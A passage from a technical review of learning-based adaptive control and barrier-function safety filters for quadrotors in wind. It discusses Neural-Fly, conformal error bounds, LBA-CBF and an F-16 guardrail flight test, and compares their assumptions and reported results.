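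With a single constant basis function, no λ and no tracking term, P settles at √(QR) and the law becomes

dâ/dt = √(Q/R) (y − â)

which is a disturbance observer with a gain of √(Q/R). The gain is high when the wind changes fast and low when the measurements are noisy, as in the earlier trade-off. Neural-Fly adds functions that carry the effect of the drone's own motion, so the weights have less to follow.

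The step-by-step version of the law in the supplement to the Neural-Fly paper has a minus sign before the tracking term. The stability proof requires a plus, so the minus is probably a misprint, and anyone implementing the law should check it.

### What the stability theorem assumes

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value over time of

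C₁ |d| + C₂ |ε| + C₃ (λ |a| + |da/dt|)

Here d is the part of the wind force that no choice of weights can reproduce, ε is the noise in the measured force, and da/dt is the rate at which the correct weights change. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the gains and the basis functions. A gusty wind raises the limit by increasing da/dt, and a poorly learned model raises it by increasing d.

The theorem assumes that the noise is bounded and that the planned path has bounded derivatives, and so no sudden jumps. Unlike many results in adaptive control, it does not require the flight to keep using every weight, because the λ term stops unused weights from drifting.

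The proof also assumes that the drone delivers whatever force the controller commands. The formula for that force has no upper limit, but the test drone could lift only 2.2 times its own weight. O'Connell and colleagues leave flight near the motors' limits to future work. Nobody can measure d in a wind the drone has not yet flown in, either. The theorem still holds there, but the error it permits could be large.

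### The wind-tunnel results

In the main test, the quadrotor flew six laps of a figure-of-eight 2.5 metres wide with each of six controllers. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. Only the first two winds lie within the range used for training, and the last column gives the errors in the wind that varied between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s.

| Controller | 0 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Swinging |
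|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly with a constant basis | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with another drone's basis | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

On average, Neural-Fly reduced the error by 66 percent compared with the conventional controller, 42 percent compared with L1 and 35 percent compared with INDI. Its advantage over INDI was 54 percent in still air but only 14 percent at 12.1 m/s. L1 did well in light winds but was hardly better than the conventional controller in the strongest wind.

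Compared with the constant-basis version, which uses the same adaptation law without any learning, the learned functions cut the error by 42 percent in still air, 22 percent at 12.1 m/s and 43 percent in the swinging wind. The basis learned on another drone also worked well, although that drone weighed little more than half as much and had no tilted rotors. Errors with that basis were 8 to 19 percent higher than with the drone's own.

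All the controllers ran at 50 hertz on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The INDI system with optical motor sensors ran ten times as fast. The comparison therefore shows what works best on ordinary hardware, but not whether a learned basis would beat INDI on a drone built for fast control.

A controller's accuracy also depends on how precisely the drone's position is measured. Indoors, a camera system located the drone to within about a centimetre. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 17 km/h (4.7 m/s), Neural-Fly's mean error was 7.5 cm, about twice its indoor error in a similar wind.

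### Does an unseen wind lie in the span of what was learned?

The central claim behind Neural-Fly is that a wind absent from the training data requires only new weights on the same functions. In mathematical terms, the wind's force lies in the span of those functions. This is exactly true in the simple case of a drone flying downwind. Doubling the wind from 6 to 12 m/s changes the weights on 1, v and v² from 36c, −12c and c to 144c, −24c and c, and the three functions fit the force as well as before.

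O'Connell and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed set of functions with adjustable weights can approximate any smooth force as closely as one likes, provided there are enough functions and the states and winds stay within a bounded range. The proof shows that suitable functions exist, but not that 12 minutes of flight is enough to find them.

Even in the simple case, no choice of weights makes the formula correct when the drone flies downwind faster than the wind. The air then meets the drone from the front, so the force changes direction, but c (w − v)² stays positive.

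The claim has good support at a wind speed of 4.2 m/s, where Neural-Fly had to interpolate between training winds. The drone flew a path it had not trained on, and Neural-Fly had the lowest error of all the controllers.

At 8.5 and 12.1 m/s, the controller had to extrapolate. It needed larger weights, and the network received inputs outside its training data because a drone in stronger wind leans further and runs its rotors differently. Adapting the weights does not correct a basis function that has the wrong shape at a steep tilt. O'Connell and colleagues limited how sharply the network's output can change, which makes wild predictions less likely but does not ensure accuracy. They found that the predicted and measured forces differed more at higher wind speeds.

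As the wind rose from 4.2 to 12.1 m/s, Neural-Fly's error grew by a factor of 2.4 and INDI's by a factor of 1.7. Neural-Fly's learned functions were still useful at twice the wind speed they were trained on, or about four times the force, but their advantage over INDI was shrinking. The tunnel could not produce faster wind, so the tests do not show at what speed the advantage ends. The wind was also roughly uniform across the drone in every test, unlike the air at the corner of a building.

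Ujjawal, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Structure, Adapt on the Fly*, argue that Neural-Fly interpolates between its training conditions, which limits how far it can extrapolate. They flew a 3 kg drone with a robotic arm, trained their models on payloads of 0, 200 and 400 grams, and tested them with 300 and 500 grams. With the heavier payload, Neural-Fly's tracking error rose by 32 to 43 percent, depending on the flight path and speed.

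This is weak evidence for their argument, because their own method's error rose by the same proportion, as did the error of L1, which has no training range to leave. A heavier payload most likely makes the task harder for any controller. The figures should also be treated with some caution, because in each test the rise is the same for all eight methods to within one percentage point, which is unusually close agreement for separate flights with real hardware. Ujjawal and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their own method, which also adapts linear weights. It assumes that a change in conditions looks roughly linear in the learned representation, which may not be true of an abrupt or extreme change.

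Damage and icing create forces that depend on something that never varied in training. A chipped propeller, for example, loses a share of its thrust, so the missing force grows with the rotor command instead of the airspeed. The damage also produces a torque, but Neural-Fly's weights correct only the net force on the drone. Adaptation will cancel the part of the missing thrust that resembles a mixture of the functions learned in training, but the theorem does not guarantee that the remainder is small.

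### Retraining in flight

If the old functions don't fit, a controller can learn new ones during the flight. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), Altawaitan and Atanasov train a neural model of a quadrotor in simulation. In flight, the drone's onboard computer adjusts 100 of the model's parameters, about 1 percent of the total. Carrying an extra payload of 35 percent of its weight, the drone returned to its planned height in about seven seconds. Adaptation reduced its position error by 21 percent on a figure-of-eight and 26 percent on a circle.

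*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) retrains the controller itself, a neural network that turns the drone's state into commands. Every three seconds, the software updates a model of the difference between the measured acceleration and the acceleration predicted by a simple formula. Every five seconds, it improves the controller in a differentiable simulation that includes this model. Such a simulation can calculate how a small change in each of the controller's parameters would alter the flight, so training needs far less trial and error than ordinary reinforcement learning.

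The table compares this method with two others in a detailed simulator, giving average position errors in centimetres. L1-MPC combines an L1 estimate with a controller that plans a short way ahead. DATT is a neural network that also receives an L1 estimate but stays fixed after training, which covered pushes of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The small push was 0.5 m/s² along each axis, and the large push was 2 m/s².

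| Test | Pan and colleagues | L1-MPC | DATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, small push | 0.8 | 13.4 | 0.9 |
| Hover, large push | 10.5 | 55.2 | 23.1 |
| Circle, no push | 16.7 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| Circle, large push | 34.9 | 41.0 | Crash |
| Figure-of-eight, large push | 13.7 | 28.1 | Crash |

DATT followed the circle most accurately in calm air but crashed under the large push, so its accuracy within the training range did not predict its safety outside it. Its L1 estimate may well have been correct, but the network had not been trained to respond to one that large. L1-MPC's high hovering errors are weak evidence about L1 in general, because a constant push is the easiest kind to estimate and the errors probably came from how the planner used the estimate.

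Pan and colleagues' method adapts fast enough for a new payload or a lasting change in the wind, but many gusts would be over before the controller had adapted. It usually needed two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds. With the unadapted controller, the drone hovered 1.2 metres off target under the large push. In one simulation, a smaller push reversed direction every 15 seconds and the controller took two updates to adapt each time, so it spent much of the flight adjusting. Pan and colleagues repeated the tests on real drones with a fan and added weight, using a powerful graphics card on the ground.

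*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar retraining to make a drone faster. The software also speeds up the drone along its path while the tracking error stays below a threshold, and slows it down when the error exceeds that threshold. Over about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed on a straight shuttle run rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. On an inspection route with a fan blowing across it, the flight time fell from 12 to 7 seconds.

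Ren and colleagues also clipped the propeller tips and attached a payload weighing 31 percent as much as the drone, separately and together. The tracking error was high at first and dropped sharply after a single update. The drone then settled at a lower top speed than when it was intact. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that a controller can adapt to new physics. But they altered the drone between flights, and each update took about nine seconds, so the result does not show that a drone could survive losing a propeller tip in the air.

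When a better model lowers the tracking error, the system flies faster until the error approaches the threshold again, which leaves little room for the next gust. An operator who cares more about safety than speed could use the better model without increasing speed.

| Method | What changes in flight | Time to respond | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, INDI | Estimate of the force | About 0.03 s, plus other delays | On board |
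| Neural-Fly | 12 weights | Updates every 0.02 s | On board |
| Altawaitan and Atanasov | 100 model parameters | About 7 s | On board |
| Pan and colleagues | Force model and controller | 10 to 15 s | On the ground |
| Ren and colleagues | Force model, controller and speed | About 9 s per update | On the ground |

None of these groups tested icing. Ice adds weight, spoils the shape of the blades and keeps building up, so a controller would have to keep adapting while the available thrust fell. Adaptation can also hide a problem of this kind, because the drone stays on its path by using thrust that its pilot believes is in reserve, and the tracking error barely grows until that reserve is gone.

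### Good tracking and collisions

A small tracking error prevents collisions only if the clearance is larger than the error and the drone can fly the planned path. O'Connell and colleagues tested the first condition by using Neural-Fly to fly an 85 cm wide drone through 110 cm wide gates, which left about 10 cm of clearance. The wind was 3.1 m/s in most of these flights and never exceeded 4.9 m/s.

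Neural-Fly's error on the figure-of-eight averaged 3.7 cm in the 4.2 m/s wind, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 cm, so an error of 10 cm would be very rare. At 12.1 m/s, the average was 8.7 cm and the standard deviation about 3.6 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, they would exceed 10 cm about a third of the time. Not every error would be towards the edge of the gate, but the margin that was ample in light wind would be gone, even though Neural-Fly was still the most accurate controller in the test.

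The second condition fails when the path leads through wind the drone cannot resist. BRACE, developed by Choi and colleagues, therefore uses its wind estimate to change the path. Two filters estimate the disturbance from the residual. One is designed for wind that changes slowly and the other for wind that changes quickly, and the software weights them by how well each fits the data. Choi and colleagues call the result a belief. It consists of the estimated disturbance in two directions, the uncertainty of each estimate and the probability that the wind is changing quickly.

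The planner has two parts, trained together by reinforcement learning. A nominal part picks a velocity towards the goal without using the belief, and a residual part adds a correction for the wind. Switching off the correction would be a poor fallback if the estimator failed. When Choi and colleagues removed it after training, the success rate fell from 59.4 to 15.9 percent on one of their two main simulated courses and from 65.6 percent to zero on the other.

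The table compares BRACE with a controller that has the same wind estimate but follows a fixed path midway between the obstacles, and with a planner that has no wind estimate. It shows how often each simulated drone reached the goal without a collision. The Corridor course has two wind zones and the Quadrant course has four.

| Course and wind force / weight | Fixed path, wind estimate | Free path, no estimate | BRACE |
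|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrant, 0.1 to 0.5 | 41.8% | 45.1% | 59.4% |
| Quadrant, 0.2 to 0.4 | 48.4% | 61.8% | 81.1% |
| Corridor, 0.1 to 0.5 | 47.4% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| Corridor, 0.2 to 0.4 | 66.8% | 87.0% | 100.0% |

In these winds, being able to choose the route helped more than having a wind estimate used only for tracking. The planner without an estimate did better on every course than the controller that had one but could not leave its path.

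BRACE's perfect score on the Corridor course fell to 65.6 percent when the range of winds widened. The strongest winds probably caused much of the drop. At its 25-degree tilt limit, the drone can balance a sideways force of only 0.47 times its weight. In the wider range, 44 percent of flights meet a wind force above 0.4 times the drone's weight in at least one of the two zones, which leaves almost no tilt for steering.

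Choi and colleagues also flew the 27-gram quadrotor through wind from their four blowers. In each arrangement, they flew it 20 times with the belief and 20 times with a planner trained without it.

| Wind zones | Successes with belief | Successes without belief | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing in opposite directions | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.176 |
| Pushing in the same direction | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.025 |

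The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the belief had no effect. Only the second result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although both differences are in the same direction. The smallest distance to an obstacle was slightly greater on average with the belief, but chance could explain that difference in both arrangements.

The obstacles existed only in software, and Choi and colleagues judged each flight afterwards from its recorded positions. Even with the belief, 11 of the 40 flights failed. The training penalises paths that come too close to an obstacle, but does not guarantee before take-off that the drone will stay clear.

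## Safety filters that allow for an unknown disturbance

Better tracking and a wind-aware planner make collisions less likely. A safety filter changes only the commands that could lead to a collision, and it can also come with a proof that the drone will not collide as long as the disturbance stays within a stated bound.

### Approaching a wall

Let x be a drone's distance from a wall in metres, so that the drone is safe as long as x ≥ 0. Suppose that the command sets a velocity u, positive away from the wall, and that the wind adds a drift d:

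dx/dt = u + d

A control barrier function is a function of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe. Here x itself will do. The filter limits how fast that function may decrease:

dx/dt ≥ −αx

where α is a positive constant. The drone may approach quickly from far away but only slowly when it is close. If the rule always holds, x can never fall below x(0) e^(−αt), which is always positive.

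The filter does not know d. It has an estimate d̂, from a disturbance observer for example, and an error bound D, so the true drift could be as low as d̂ − D. Applying the rule to that worst case gives

u + d̂ − D ≥ −αx

With α = 1 per second, x = 2 m, d̂ = −1 m/s and D = 0.5 m/s, the command may not fall below −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 m/s. A command of −0.3 m/s passes unchanged, and a command of −1.5 m/s becomes −0.5 m/s. At a command of −0.5 m/s, the drone approaches at 2 m/s, the limit at that distance, if the drift is the worst the bound allows (−1.5 m/s). If the drift equals the estimate, the drone approaches at 1.5 m/s, which is 0.5 m/s below the limit because the filter allows for the error bound.

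Now suppose that the true drift is −2 m/s, while d̂ and D stay the same and the controller keeps pushing towards the wall. The filter returns the lowest command it permits, and the distance follows

dx/dt = −αx − 0.5

The drone reaches the wall at 0.5 m/s after 1.6 seconds, although every command satisfied the rule. If the disturbance estimate becomes accurate before then, the excess may do no harm.

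A real drone tilts to change its acceleration, and the rule above limits only its velocity. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, derives the extra step for a quadrotor among round obstacles. In the case of the wall, let v be the velocity, a the commanded acceleration and d the acceleration due to wind. The quantity ψ = v + αx is non-negative whenever the drone obeys the velocity rule. Treating ψ as a second barrier function, with dψ/dt ≥ −αψ, gives

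a + d + 2αv + α²x ≥ 0

The filter again replaces d with d̂ − D. Each obstacle adds one such inequality, and the filter searches for the command that satisfies them all with the least change from the original. This is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve a hundred times a second.

### Where the error bound comes from

An engineer can fix the disturbance bound D before the flight. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, do this for a simulated quadrotor's attitude. They calculate in advance a set of tilts and rotation rates, and a simple control law that keeps the drone inside the set under every disturbance up to the bound. In flight, the filter applies that law only near the edge of the set. Because the bound is chosen before take-off, it may turn out to be too small to be safe or too large to be useful.

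Software can also learn the bound from flight data. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotor through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory, where air from the rotors bounced off the walls. Their software predicts the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps and sets the bound at three standard deviations on either side of the mean. It then calculates every state the drone could reach. This method, called reachability analysis, needs a disturbance bound just as a barrier function does.

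The software judged 25 percent of the learning controller's actions in the canyon safe when it used a fixed worst-case bound, and 63 percent when it used the learned bound, which let the controller practise much more. These percentages measure how seldom the software intervened, not how safe the drone was. The drone moved towards the exit in steps of 5 cm, at least ten seconds apart, which gave the software plenty of time to learn the pattern. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that their method does not cover abrupt pushes, such as a person shoving the drone in mid-air.

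A third option is to list many possible disturbances and keep those that best explain the drone's latest motion. LBA-CBF, described below, does this with up to 250,000 candidates.

### Neural Barriers

The most complete attempt to learn both the estimate and its error bound in flight dates from October 2026. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, run three processes at different speeds. (Lishuo Pan, the first author, is not the Pan of *Learning on the Fly*.)

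- A hundred times a second, the filter solves the optimisation problem with the latest d̂ and D.
- About twice a second, a neural network that predicts the residual finishes another round of training and replaces the previous version.
- Ten times a second, a separate process recalculates D from the network's latest errors.

The network learns only what a simple model of the drone leaves out. In training, the software starts from a recorded state, uses the simple model and the network together to predict the drone's state at the next measurement, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This method avoids calculating accelerations from noisy velocity readings and works with unevenly spaced measurements. The estimate is a weighted sum of the outputs of three small networks. The oldest network has the least weight and is dropped when a new one arrives.

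Training takes time, so the network in use always reflects past conditions. Pan and colleagues accept this delay, measure how wrong the current network is, and widen the safety margin to match.

### Conformal prediction from scratch

D comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose the software has recorded nine of the network's errors. If these and the next error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally probable, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the largest. The largest of the first nine is therefore a bound on the tenth that holds with 90 percent probability.

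This argument does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the network is any good. A poor network simply gets a larger bound. For n errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the bound is the error in position

(1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up,

when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. With the 120 errors that Neural Barriers can store in flight, about one second of data, a 90 percent bound is the 109th smallest. With fewer than nine errors the bound is infinite.

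A drone's errors are not exchangeable, because those from the last tenth of a second predict the next one better than those from a second ago. Pan and colleagues therefore use the weighted version of conformal prediction that *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The latest error has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ between 0 and 1. The next error has weight 1 and is treated as infinitely large as a precaution. D is then the smallest value for which the errors no larger than D make up at least 90 percent of the total weight. If ρ is 0.95 and the software records 120 errors a second, an error from a quarter of a second ago has a weight of about 0.21.

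The software clears the stored errors whenever it switches to a new network, because those errors describe the old one. Every error that counts towards D therefore comes from data that the current network was not trained on.

### What a sudden gust does to the guarantee

Barber and colleagues prove how much of the promised coverage can disappear when conditions change:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

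Here wᵢ is the weight of past error i, and dᵢ measures how detectable it would be if that error and the next one were swapped, from 0 if the swap could never be detected to 1 if it always would be. Under slow drift, recent errors have a small dᵢ and old errors have a small wᵢ, so little coverage is lost.

A sudden gust is the worst case. Suppose the network was accurate until the gust struck, and every error since then has been larger than any before it. Then dᵢ is 1 for every error from before the gust. If the store of 120 errors was full when the gust struck and the wind stays steady afterwards, the formula gives the following minimum coverage for a bound meant to hold 90 percent of the time.

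| Time since the gust | Equal weights | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 s | 1% | 39% |
| 0.25 s | 16% | 70% |
| 0.5 s | 40% | 86% |
| 1 s | 90% | 90% |

When the gust strikes, the guarantee gives no useful minimum coverage, though actual coverage can recover faster than the guaranteed minimums. With equal weights, D jumps to the level of the new errors once 12 of the 120 errors are from after the gust, which takes 0.1 seconds. With ρ = 0.95, two new errors are enough. Waiting for the next recalculation can add up to 0.1 seconds, and smoothing the noisy signals adds further delay. In 0.2 seconds, a push of 3 m/s² gives the drone 0.6 m/s of unwanted speed, which is harmless in the open but can be dangerous beside a wall.

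The second assumption concerns smoothness. Nobody can measure the true residual directly, so the software needs a substitute to calculate the network's error. One option is to divide the change in velocity between two measurements by the time between them and subtract the acceleration that the simple model predicts. This is easy, but the resulting bound is only as good as the approximation. The other option is a theorem by Pan and colleagues that works from errors in the predicted state:

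error of the residual ≤ (L₁ l₁ + L₂ l₂) / 2 + (L₂ + 2) q

where q is the conformal bound on the prediction error, L₁ and L₂ limit how sharply the true and the learned residual can vary with the drone's state, and l₁ and l₂ limit how fast the actual and predicted states change.

In the proof, the residual depends only on the drone's state, so the force can change only as the drone moves. This holds for a drone flying through a fan's steady air stream if the edge of the stream is not too sharp. It fails when a gust hits a hovering drone, because the force changes while the state hardly does, and no finite L₁ covers that case. The proof also considers the prediction error over one unit of time, whereas the software predicts one measurement ahead. Users of the formula should therefore count time in measurements, because counting in seconds can give a bound far below the actual error.

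The theorem's bound also makes the filter more cautious. In one simulation, a force alternately pulled the drone towards an obstacle and pushed it away. The drone stayed an average of 0.36 metres from the obstacle's edge with the approximate bound and 2.62 metres with the theorem's bound. A robust filter, which assumes the worst residual that the data allow, kept it 1.59 metres away, so the theorem's bound was more cautious than the method it was meant to improve on. Pan and colleagues used the approximate bound in their real flights, so the theorem does not cover those results.

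The coverage figure also applies to single moments. A drone that makes 100 decisions a second makes 2,500 on a 25-second lap, and with 90 percent coverage about 250 of them could rely on a bound that is too small. A barrier function proves safety only if its rule holds at every moment, so 90 percent coverage does not mean that 90 percent of flights are free of violations. It also does not imply a 10 percent collision rate, because an error beyond the bound does harm only if it pushes the drone towards an obstacle, lasts long enough and comes when the drone is already near its limit. In simulation, Pan and colleagues aimed for 60 percent coverage and measured between 57 and 67 percent with online learning, yet the drone never entered a forbidden area in 60 runs.

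### A 38-gram quadrotor in 7.6 m/s wind

For the real flights, Pan and colleagues used a 38-gram Crazyflie drone and three box fans that blew at 7.62 m/s. The planned path was a figure-of-eight that passed straight through two obstacles, and the filter had to keep the drone at least 1 metre from the centre of each. They tested each filter five times for 150 seconds. The closest approaches in the table are calculated from the average lowest value of the barrier function.

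| Filter | Time in violation | Closest approach to a centre | Mean distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06% | 1.01 m | 27 cm |
| Robust adaptive, two versions | 53% | 0.93 and 0.94 m | 6 cm |
| Neural Barriers, first network from 4 s of flight | 1.43% | 0.88 m | 18 cm |
| Neural Barriers, first network from 20 s of flight | 0.38% | 0.99 m | 16 cm |
| Neural Barriers, trained on one earlier flight | 0.41% | 0.98 m | 14 cm |
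| Neural Barriers, trained on two earlier flights | 1.38% | 0.97 m | 12 cm |

The robust adaptive filters also learn in flight, but they only adjust a few constants in a fixed formula for the residual. That formula did not fit the wind, and the drone spent more than half its time too close to an obstacle.

Neural Barriers did far better than those filters. The robust filter had the fewest violations of all, but Neural Barriers let the drone fly at roughly half the distance from the limit. After a second training flight, the drone flew 2 cm closer on average, but its time in violation more than tripled, from about 0.6 to 2.1 seconds per flight. An operator who does not need the extra space would be safer with the robust filter or with a wider margin around each obstacle.

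The fans did not move, so the drone met the same airflow at the same point on every lap. A network can learn such a pattern, and the smoothness assumption allows for it. The flights are therefore good evidence about steady wind that varies from place to place, but weak evidence about a gust that arrives without warning.

An earlier version of the system shows how much the error bound contributes. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, used the same kind of network but treated its estimate as correct, in effect setting D to zero. They flew a 38-gram quadrotor around a circle through a narrow 5 m/s air stream, ten times with each filter. With a plain barrier filter and no wind estimate, the quadrotor violated the safety constraint 31.1 percent of the time. The figure rose to 35.3 percent with the network learning in flight, while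 a network trained beforehand reduced it to 15.9 percent.

Pan and colleagues attribute the early errors to a "learning delay", during which the filter relies on a network trained on too little data. The two sets of flights are hard to compare because they used different courses and winds. The simulations were the same apart from a somewhat different barrier setting. In them, the online version without an error bound was in violation 38 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the disturbance, and the version with a bound never was.

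### LBA-CBF and its 250,000 candidate forces

A network that needs half a second or more for each update is slow by the standards of a gust. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, avoid training altogether. Their software stores a bank of candidate models, each with a different disturbance, and in every control cycle it does the following:

1. It calculates, for each candidate, where the last command should have taken the drone.
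2. It compares these predictions with the measured state and adds up each candidate's squared errors over the last few cycles.
3. It keeps the best candidate and any others whose total error is within a set tolerance of the best.
4. It finds the command closest to the original that satisfies the barrier rule for every candidate it has kept.

The tolerance serves the same purpose as D. At zero, the filter guards against only the best candidate, and at a very high setting it guards against the entire bank. In simulation, raising the tolerance in two steps increased the drone's median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 21.0 and then to 26.7 cm.

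For flights with a real Crazyflie, the bank held 500 values of the wind force in each of two horizontal directions, or 250,000 combinations. The software used only measurements from the last three cycles, so those from before a gust were no longer used 0.06 seconds after it began. A window this short makes the choice of candidate more sensitive to sensor noise.

AL-Sunni and colleagues compared LBA-CBF with a fixed filter, which was identical except that it assumed no disturbance. When a fan pushed the hovering drone towards an obstacle, the drone crashed after about 8 seconds with the fixed filter. With LBA-CBF, it hovered for more than twice as long without a violation. They then flew the drone past the obstacle to a goal eight times with each filter. The drone came too close to the obstacle in six flights with the fixed filter and in none with LBA-CBF. Chance alone would produce such a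 difference less than once in a hundred such experiments.

In the last test, a weight swung from the drone on a rope, so the force on it kept changing. The drone stayed clear. AL-Sunni and colleagues then cut the rope in flight, and LBA-CBF adapted to the release. They could not repeat the cut with the fixed filter, which had already failed with the weight attached. This is the closest any of these groups came to testing a sudden change on a real drone, but it was a single demonstration, and it removed a force instead of adding one.

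A simulation allowed a broader comparison. The drone carried an unknown payload of 30 percent of its own mass and descended through five gates in a side wind that reversed three times. It started from the same 26 positions with each filter.

| Filter | No collision | Goal reached safely |
|---|---|---|
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive | 88% | 88% |
| L1 estimate | 69% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
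| Fixed worst-case bound | 100% | 0% |
| No disturbance assumed | 46% | 0% |

The filter with the fixed worst-case bound avoided every collision by making the vehicle climb out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and stay out. The comparison with the adaptive filters somewhat favours LBA-CBF, because its bank included the payload as a separate unknown. The adaptive filters could represent the payload only as an extra force, although a payload also weakens the effect of every command.

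The proof behind LBA-CBF requires that the bank always contains a candidate at least as pessimistic as the truth, that the tolerance is wide enough to keep that candidate, and that a permitted command exists. It also assumes that a sudden change in the force does not by itself put the drone outside the permitted combinations of position and speed, but a strong gust near a wall could do that. Engineers have to choose the bank at design time. In the fan tests, it covered forces up to 0.2 newtons in each direction, so a stronger wind would have been an exception of size, and no candidate described a broken propeller. The software also cannot calculate how much tolerance it needs. AL-Sunni and colleagues set the tolerance to zero in the real flights, so those results support the claim that the estimate is fast but did not test the margin.

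### When no permitted command exists

Every proof so far includes the condition that some permitted command satisfies the rule. When none does, the problem is infeasible, so the filter cannot produce a command.

In the wall example, suppose the drone can move away at no more than 1.2 m/s. With d̂ = −1 m/s and D = 0.5 m/s, the rule requires 1.5 m/s at the wall, so no permitted command satisfies it within the last 0.3 metres. With D = 0.2 m/s, some permitted command would always satisfy it. A wider error bound, chosen for safety, can therefore make the filter's problem infeasible more often. The drone may still avoid a crash when the problem is infeasible. If the true drift is only −1 m/s, full power still moves the drone away from the wall.

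The setting α matters as well. Take the drone from the earlier braking example, which can slow down at 6 m/s², and let a tailwind add up to D. For the acceleration rule to have an answer at every permitted distance and at speeds up to v, αv must not exceed 6 − D. A drone at 10 m/s may then come no closer than

v² / (6 − D)

which is 16.7 metres without wind and 50 metres if D is 4 m/s². Both are twice the distance it needs to stop, because the rule calls for the hardest braking at the start and less and less after that. With a larger α the drone could fly closer, but in some permitted states the filter would call for more braking than the rotors can supply.

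Rahmadiansah shows the consequences in a windless simulation with three obstacles. With acceleration limited to 0.75 m/s², the filter always found a command, and the drone stayed just outside the required clearance. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the filter found no command at 352 of the recorded moments, and the drone came 1.415 metres closer than allowed. Without a filter it came 1.421 metres closer, so the filter barely helped. Whenever the filter found no command, the software sent the original one, reduced to the acceleration limit, which led into the obstacle. Tracking error would not have revealed the failure, because it was lowest in the run that violated the clearance.

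The same thing happened in the gate simulation by AL-Sunni and colleagues. Before every collision they observed with an adaptive filter, the problem had become infeasible near an obstacle and the software had sent the unfiltered command. Those collisions therefore reflect this choice of emergency command as much as the quality of the wind estimates.

A gust makes infeasibility more likely because it pushes the drone towards the obstacle and increases the network's errors. Larger errors lead a filter with a conformal bound to raise D when the drone has the least thrust to spare. Above the disturbance threshold that Choi and colleagues identified, even a perfect estimate does not help.

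### Barrier functions on an F-16

One way to avoid infeasibility is to let the drone or aircraft go only where a known escape manoeuvre still works. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their filter, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, in this case a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path, h, serves as the barrier function, provided the manoeuvre also ends in a safe state. The filter then mixes two commands:

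command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

with λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As h approaches zero, λ approaches 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over. The filter has no optimisation problem that could turn out infeasible, and because both commands respect the aircraft's limits, the mixture does too.

In September 2024, the jet flew 14 tests from Edwards Air Force Base in California with a human pilot who was told to try to break the limits. In one test, the limits were a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In others, the limit was an invisible boundary on the map. The filter kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot rolled hard towards the boundary. When the pilot pressed against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth between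 the pilot and the filter.

The jet exceeded only its limits on load factor, the g-force on the pilot, and only by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had enforced these limits by capping the command instead of using a barrier function, and the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Capping the command slightly lower would have kept the jet within the limits.

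These flights show that barrier functions work on a full-sized aircraft against a determined human opponent, but not that they can handle an unknown disturbance. The filter had no wind estimate and no D, because the model leaves wind out. The omission may matter little for a fast jet with kilometres of room, but it is not always negligible. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary at 200 m/s needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it at a bank of 60 degrees. A 20 m/s tailwind would carry it about 370 metres further in that time, and the simulated manoeuvre would not include that distance.

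## Detecting that the design's assumptions have failed

The F-16 filter's model did not include wind, and the drone filters can guarantee safety only while the disturbance stays within a bound. Rushby proposed in 2008 using monitors to check such assumptions in flight, and *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) makes a similar case for drones.

### Why an assumption can fail before a requirement does

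A requirement is a condition that the drone must always meet, such as keeping a minimum distance from a wall. An assumption is something the engineers took for granted when they showed that the drone would meet the requirement, such as that the wind would stay below a certain speed.

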